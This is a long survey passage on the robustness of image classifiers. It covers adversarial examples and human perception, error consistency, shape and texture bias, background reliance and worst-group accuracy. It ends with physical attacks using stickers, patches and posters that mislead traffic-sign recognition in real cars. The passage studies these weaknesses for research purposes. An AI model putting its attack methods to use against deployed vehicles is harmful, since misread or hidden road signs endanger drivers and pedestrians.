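Among networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often about the altered digits, and even budgets below 0.1 made a network worse than an ordinary one. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the MNIST test set contains only tidy, centred digits, on which a crude cue can work well. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum helps to identify an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 don't destroy that cue. Adding shifts and rotations to the training attack made networks agree with people more often, but those trained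 with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

MNIST is the only dataset on which networks can withstand changes large enough to redraw the object. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably misled human labellers. Some defences nevertheless aim to withstand changes of 32/255.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that destroys an image's content instead of replacing it. The attack changes a CIFAR-10 photograph by an L2 distance of at least 16 while keeping the network's original label. The resulting images look like coloured noise, but the network's confidence in that label is near 1. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised only 48.5% of the images. Adversarial training did not protect against the attack. The only human test was a pilot with five people, so it remains uncertain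 how much people can still recognise.

### Whether adversarial changes affect people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on photographs with changes that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its full range, four times the usual limit. To match human vision more closely, the researchers gave the networks a layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

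Any noise might cause errors in so short a time, so the experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same but almost never changes a network's label. People made more errors with the original pattern than with the flipped one. In the other control, neither label on offer was correct. For example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" appeared in a session about cats and dogs. People chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which they would not have done if the changes had merely hidden the object.

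*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the inverted pattern (95% interval). These results don't show that people with time to look are fooled. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately kept the changes small enough for an unhurried viewer to see the right animal.

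Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 steps out of 255. In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". Some rounds asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points (95% interval). A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain this result, because it would have led people to choose the same picture for both questions.

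With the smallest budget, 2/255, people made that choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the images. People therefore share some of the networks' sensitivity to these patterns, but only very weakly. When participants had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16/255.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people can guess the label that a machine will give. Their images included television-like static, collages of features, altered digits and photographs of 3D objects, and people's guesses reliably agreed with the machine's labels. But a person can predict that a network will call a yellow and black pattern a school bus without seeing a bus in it. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied with *What do adversarial images tell us about human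 vision?*, which found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and the available labels, which suggests that people had made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

Bartoldson and colleagues found their deceptive images by attacking a highly robust network, so none of these studies contradicts their result. Their paper cites a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, in which images made for robust networks fooled people more easily than images made for ordinary ones.

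### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different images. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how far their failures coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the formula as

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

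Here p_obs is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Suppose that a person and a network each label 80 of 100 images correctly.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

The observed share is 0.80 and the expected share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. κ would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they were identical. Klein and colleagues prove that when the accuracies are equal, κ can be read as a rate of copying, so here the network behaves as if it had copied the person's result on 38% of the images and worked independently on the rest. The measure ignores which wrong label each observer chose, so a person who calls a cat "dog" and a network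 that calls it "truck" count as consistent.

Unequal accuracies limit κ. Suppose the network improves to 95 correct answers and the person also gets all five of the remaining images wrong. The observed share is 0.85 and the expected share 0.77, so κ is only 0.35. A perfect network always scores 0. Low values for highly accurate networks may therefore reflect their accuracy more than unusual errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the low values in the original work.

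The measure is also noisy. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential comparison of 52 models. When they recalculated published results with intervals, the general gap between people and machines held up, but many differences between individual models did not.

#### Recent comparisons

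Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 filled silhouettes that ten people had labelled in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average consistency between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level. Part of that shortfall may come from the accuracy limit, and the intervals are wide because there were only 80 images.

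People's scores also depend on how they view the images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 960 two-choice questions about images. People scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score and six beat the second, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest at 93.5%. But the model that agreed most with the majority of people had a κ of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person with unlimited time and the majority of the others.

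### Images built to expose disagreement

Photographs are a weak test of whether a network and a person classify images the same way, because both usually label them correctly. Researchers can instead search for images on which the two are likely to disagree.

Model metamers are images that a network treats as the same although they look different to people. The reversed images that Jacobsen and colleagues made are an example. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that people's ability to recognise one network's metamers closely tracked other networks' ability to recognise them. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people recognised such images more easily when they came from a network trained to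 resist L2 attacks than from a standard one.

This is compatible with the finding that robust networks ignore too much, despite the apparent conflict, because the studies test different things. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the final label changes under a limited alteration, while metamer studies let the image differ greatly from the original and compare what remains recognisable. Adversarial training can improve results in metamer studies while worsening them on Tramèr and colleagues' test.

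Controversial stimuli are images built to make two models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced them in 2020 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing the pixels until two networks confidently gave different labels. When one network was ordinary and the other robust, people tended to agree with the robust one. People often couldn't recognise the images made with two robust networks, which made it hard to tell which network was closer to human judgement.

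Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. They chose two labels, such as "lion" and "container ship", and looked for an image x that minimised

−ln f(lion | x) − ln g(container ship | x),

where f and g are the probabilities from two robust ImageNet networks. This is low only if the first network is confident of a lion and the second of a ship. The search produced 1,008 images from four networks and eight labels. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image, choosing between its two labels.

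Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks give opposite answers and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But none of the four networks agreed with people noticeably more often than the others. In a simulation where one network's probabilities did match human judgement, that network agreed with the simulated people about 86% of the time.

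The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The networks that best withstood attacks did not agree with participants more often, although 17 networks may be too few to detect a moderate relationship.

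## Texture, shape, background and pose as sources of systematic error

Neural networks can classify images using visual cues such as shape, texture, colour and background. A network can systematically misread unaltered photographs when it relies on a cue that usually accompanies a label but does not determine whether the label is correct. For example, it may label photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird". To find out which cue a network uses, researchers have to separate cues that normally occur together.

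### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the effects of shape and texture by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of a second. In their best-known image, a cat has an elephant's skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%. It labelled the combined image "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

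The full test has 1,280 such images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures in 16 categories. All four networks in the study had labelled every source image correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and there was no right answer. Shape and texture cues conflict in these images, unlike in bistable drawings such as the duck-rabbit, where one outline supports two readings.

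The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 200 images, the texture category for 600 and some other category for 480. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the 480 other answers are excluded.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

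Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks rely on texture partly because small patches of an ImageNet photograph contain enough evidence for most of the dataset's labels. BagNet-9, a network that combines evidence from separate patches of at most 9 × 9 pixels, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting to make local texture useless. When they trained and tested both networks on these images, BagNet-9 scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

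Training on the repainted images also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so a convolutional network can learn to classify mainly by shape. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either shape or texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A network's shape bias can also rise while it gets worse at recognising shapes, if its recognition of textures falls by a larger proportion.

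The test also restricts the choice of answers. If a network's top three labels for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the recorded answer is "cat". When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from the full list of labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three-quarters. The published scores therefore describe a minority of the networks' answers.

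*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also points out problems with the images themselves. The "texture" of a chair or a clock includes colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the background, with the texture, so the image contains far more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

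Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured the effect of the textured background by removing the texture outside the object and retesting 86 networks. Shape bias rose substantially for most of them, on a version of the score that adjusts for how well each network recognises shapes. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from training on repainted images, although the networks themselves had not changed.

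Style transfer defines texture by how strongly pairs of a network's internal features occur together, regardless of position. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested how well these statistics match human judgement. They had a program sort 5,640 photographs into 47 groups using only the statistics, then compared the groups with 47 classes that people had named, such as "striped" and "woven". Knowing a photograph's group gave at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify its class. A better sorting method might recover more, but "texture" in the cue-conflict test is only a rough match for what people mean by the word.

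Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten of the classes, such as "hourglass", are recognisable by shape alone, and ten, such as "strawberry", by texture alone. Each image shows one cue in isolation. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct first choice earns 1 and a second choice 0.5. For a standard ResNet-50, texture made up 0.49 of the combined score, compared with a texture bias of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. These figures are compatible because REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue alone, while cue-conflict images measure which cue prevails when the two disagree.

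### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in an image, rather than setting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall layout, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people judged the same images as the networks, this time choosing from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original.

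| | Layout shuffled | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the 28% figure for the same design, so convolution itself does not cause the weakness. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, had the results closest to people's.

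The comparison between texture and shape is uneven. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from the unequal strength of the two treatments. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the loss of shape. Some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may have prepared the networks for this test.

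Comparing people and networks on the same treatment avoids the first of these problems. When the texture was smoothed, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network depended on texture much more than people did.

The right cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour was especially damaging to a ResNet-50 trained on medical images, while one trained on satellite images relied more on texture. Neither is necessarily a fault; for example, a field or a residential area seen from above has a typical texture but no typical outline.

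### Testing the shape of the whole object

A network can do well with local shapes and still fail to use the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to show either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant. Because both pictures contain exactly the same pieces, a network that only tallies local evidence cannot tell them apart.

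The test has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine animals. A network earns credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, which random guessing would do 1/81 of the time, or 1.2%. BagNets, which use only small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams between the pieces are unlikely to reveal the correct labels.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
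| Vision transformer trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

These two networks have almost the same design and ImageNet accuracy, yet one scored three times as high as the other on the anagrams. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best networks approached the human score and had learned either from images with text or, like DINOv2, from unlabeled images. To see how DINOv2 scored so well, the researchers let each image patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers sharply lowered its score, while blocking the nearby patches instead made little difference.

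Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the anagram score. Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training did not improve the use of either shape or texture, even though it raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises whole shapes. It also doesn't show whether the network fails on the same images as people, which is what error consistency measures.

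When shape and texture conflict and the texture fills the picture, standard ImageNet networks usually classify by texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found the same preference in standard networks on a smaller dataset, and a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with guidance from a language model. Convolutional networks also use local shape heavily, so the broader claim that they recognise textures instead of shapes is incorrect. Their main weakness is in combining the parts of a shape.

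### Training modelled on infant vision

Babies start with blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless vision, while networks train on sharp images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match. Early in training, the images were blurred and nearly grey, and a filter deleted their weakest patterns. The images then gradually became normal, with each pass through the training set representing one to four months of life.

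On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the new training raised the bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version reached a bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The strongest reached 0.90, which is within the human range.

Contrast mattered most. In a smaller experiment with the stronger version, limiting contrast alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while limiting sharpness alone raised it only to 0.41. Showing the same alterations in random order produced a lower shape bias, so the order of the images also helped.

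Because of the problems with shape bias, a separate test of abstract shapes is better evidence. Each image is a scene whose contents form the outline of an unrelated object. A network given the strongest version of the training identified only 36.2% of the outlines, though that was well above the 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and the 14.3% for one trained on repainted images.

### Backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how backgrounds affect image classification. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 96.2% of the original photographs, but only 76.3% of the objects on backgrounds from random classes.

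Misleading backgrounds explain only part of the drop of 19.9 percentage points, because cutting and pasting also leaves rough edges and other traces. To separate the two effects, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class. Accuracy on these images was 82.3%. Both sets of edited images had the same kind of traces, so the 6.0-point difference in accuracy between them was the effect of misleading backgrounds. For a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs from the nine classes, the difference was 14.3 points.

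Average accuracy over random backgrounds is a poor guide to accuracy on the worst ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. Networks trained on backgrounds alone labelled 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Because backgrounds help predict the label, training rewards networks for using them.

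Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used 20 ImageNet networks to find the one-to-one pairing of eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background that gave the lowest average accuracy, then tested another 20. Li also pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any network whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. On new photographs, the 14 remaining networks had an average accuracy of 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one.

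Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of this drop. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the same objects appeared on some backgrounds instead of plain grey. Each figure is an average over the networks that selected that pairing.

| Object | Clouds | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
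| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Background reliance is thus severe for some objects and almost absent for others. Clutter may explain part of the effect on airplanes, since windows and walls can hide the outline of a wing. But it is unlikely to explain everything, because airplane scores still fell 36.5 points against the sea, which is fairly plain.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tests models that compare images with text, and separates the effect of any change of background from the added effect of changing the type of scene. It uses 23,176 pictures of birds in which only the background differs. Replacing a scene with another of the same type changed the lead of the model's original label. Replacing a land scene with a water scene, or the reverse, changed it 1.67 times as much for a model from OpenAI and 1.39 times as much for SigLIP.

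### Worst-group accuracy

Rare combinations of object and background have little effect on average accuracy. Errors on them are easier to detect with worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the standard dataset for this measure, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The model must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images for each of the four combinations of bird type and background.

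| Group | Training images | Label from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

A program that classified the birds using only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly, an average accuracy of 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

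Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, only slightly above that of the background-only program, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. If the test groups are weighted in the same proportions, misclassifying 40% of these birds lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

The obvious remedy is to train for the worst group instead of the average:

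min over θ of max over g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | group g ].

This resembles adversarial training, except that the worst case is a group of images instead of a change to the pixels. A large network can memorise the training set, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. No group then stands out as the worst, although the network may still fail on new images from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

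| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Worst group, large weights penalised | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The second row suggests that the network learned the background first and the birds later. The difference between the second and third rows is hardly noticeable from average accuracy alone.

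This method needs examples of the rare groups. When Roder and Schweighofer removed both rare groups from the training set, its worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Their own method creates the missing combinations of bird and background. It trains a small network to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 images with hand-marked patches. It then fills in the holes that the birds leave and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% without any examples of the rare groups.

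Larger models trained on broader data have the same difficulty. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL had 70.6% even when prompted to ignore the background. Some of CLIP's errors may have occurred because it didn't connect the words "waterbird" and "landbird" with the right species, since its overall accuracy was only 60.0% with two possible answers.

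### Unusual poses, difficult photographs and corruptions

The angle from which an object appears can also make it hard for a network to recognise. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) found that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool networks. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the study treats this as an attack in which the attacker knows the network's weights and may turn or move an object in three dimensions, by any amount, before a program renders the image. The threat model has no perturbation budget because a bus remains a bus however far it turns. But some views, such as a bus seen from directly below, may hide what the object is, so a fair test has to check that people can recognise it.

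Two collections of real photographs test similar weaknesses. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, from unusual viewpoints and in varied rooms. A tester cannot tell which of these changes caused a lower score, but could change them one at a time in a rendered scene. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. That network's score is therefore low by design, and testers need other networks' scores to judge whether the photographs are difficult in general. Li's division of the networks into two halves deals with the same problem.

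Corruptions are changes such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression that degrade an image but are not designed to fool a particular network. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies them to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Scores are averages over the corrupted images, not worst cases.

Geirhos and colleagues reported that training on repainted images made a ResNet-50 more accurate under every distortion they tried except blur. They attributed this to the network's reliance on shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that repainting may improve robustness regardless of shape bias, so varied training images may be enough by themselves to make a network more robust.

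The infant-vision training did help with blur, as expected, since it began with blurred images. As blur increased, the network's accuracy roughly followed people's, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply. Lu and colleagues also tested 16 other corruptions at five severities. At high severities, their network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor.

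Across the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, the anagram score correlated at 0.81 with accuracy under noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the object instead of the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. Networks that recognise whole shapes tend to do better in both respects. But the best of them also had different training data and methods, so the correlations don't prove that whole-shape recognition is the cause.

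### Finding groups of errors automatically

Worst-group accuracy works only if someone already knows which groups to measure. Sagawa and colleagues defined theirs in advance. For an unfamiliar network, a program can look for groups in three steps:

1. Collect the images that the network got wrong and cluster them by similarity, using the internal features of a model such as CLIP.
2. Describe what the images in each cluster have in common, for example "airplanes in front of buildings". A vision-language model can write the description.
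3. Find or generate new images that fit the description, and compare the network's error rate on them with its error rate on similar images that don't.

The third step matters most, because a clustering program will divide any set of errors into clusters, whether or not the errors in each cluster share a cause. A description may also fit as many images that the network labels correctly. If the network misreads 30% of new images of airplanes in front of buildings and 29% of other new airplane images, the description doesn't explain the errors.

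Testing many descriptions produces false alarms even with new images. Suppose a program proposes 200 descriptions, 20 of which identify real weaknesses. A statistical test that detects 80% of real weaknesses and wrongly flags 5% of the other descriptions would flag 16 real weaknesses and 9 false ones, so 36% of the flagged descriptions would be wrong. Retesting those 25 on a second set of new images would leave about 13 real weaknesses and, on average, fewer than one false one.

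Li's experiment shows the value of testing on new images, although it searched combinations of known labels instead of clusters. Li searched all 40,320 possible pairings. The hardest pairing lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on the photographs used for the search, but Li considered this drop too uncertain to count after allowing for the number of pairings searched. The drop of 6.6 points on new photographs did count, and a third set of photographs also showed a drop. When Li left out airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the hardest pairing of the remaining labels still lowered accuracy on new photographs, but that drop was too uncertain to count.

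## Stickers, patterns and written words in the scene

The attacks described so far change pixel values directly, so the attacker needs access to the image file. Someone who can reach only the object, such as a road sign, has to alter its surface and let a camera take the picture. The alteration may be visible, since few people are suspicious of a sticker or graffiti. But it has to work from many distances and angles, in different light, and despite printers' imperfect reproduction of colours. It must also be strong enough for the camera to record, and it can't extend to the background. The area a sticker covers is a more useful measure of such an attack than a perturbation budget for each pixel, because the sticker can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

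### Averaging over viewpoints

Expectation over transformation, which testers also use against randomised defences, began as a method for physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for a single alteration that works on average over many views of an object:

max over x′ of E[ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ], subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε.

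Here x is the original surface, x′ is the altered one, and t is a randomly chosen view, including distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. E is the average over these views, P is the probability the network gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and d measures the visible difference.

Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.8 from both. The average logarithm is −2.31 for the first pattern and −0.22 for the second, so the method selects the second. Making a pattern work reliably across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change.

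The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with altered colours and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier whose weights they knew labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. A baseball altered to be classified as "espresso" got that label 59% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing did not cause the errors.

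### Patches and altered stop signs

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. They trained it to work on average across many photographs, positions and views, and set no limit on how much it could change the pixels it covered. VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, was 97% confident in the label "banana" for a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table. When the researchers put the sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well.

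The researchers think the sticker works because a classifier that gives each image one label has to learn which item stands out most, and the sticker stands out more than any real object. They therefore expected a system that labels each object separately to call the sticker a toaster and still find the banana. On a phone app they had not designed it for, the sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

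In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs so that classifiers would label them as speed limit signs. They photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the intended wrong label.

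| Alteration | Classifier trained on | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs, with US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The researchers had also built both classifiers themselves, knew their weights, and cropped every image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and about 60% on the second.

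No one crops the images for a car, so it uses a detector, which finds objects in the whole scene, draws a box around each and labels it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both found every altered sign in the published photographs, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that the detectors resisted the attack because their boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time. They also suggest that the classifiers were easier to attack because they used 32 × 32 images.

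This tested transfer, since nobody had designed the stickers to fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version did fool YOLO.

### From a misread sign to a car's behaviour

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used two public detectors to make the patterns. They drove past the sign three times for each of 30 combinations of method, detector, car and type of sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

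Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid a stop sign from the same car on all three drives. The other cars may still be vulnerable on the road, because the tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but less than four at 30 mph, which gives it fewer chances to read the scene correctly despite an attack.

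Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability *f* at each of *m* independent moments, then

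P(sign stays hidden) = fᵐ, and P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With *f* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the probabilities are 3% and 97%. A test that averages over video frames would give 50% for both attacks. When the attacker knew the detector's weights, the method by Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its success rate under a version of this formula was 6.6%. A pattern that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19, so the moments are not independent and the true rate may be higher.

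Memory also doesn't fully explain the failures. Both successful attacks were on a car with sign memory, and all six attacks on the one car without it failed. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to work.

By the same formula, false signs should be easier to produce. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes posters that lack features people rely on, such as the word "STOP". In outdoor videos taken from up to 30 metres away, a version of YOLO mistook the posters for real signs in 83.3% of frames overall. At night, the rate for the false stop sign was 47.8%, which could still be enough to mislead a car that stores the signs it detects.

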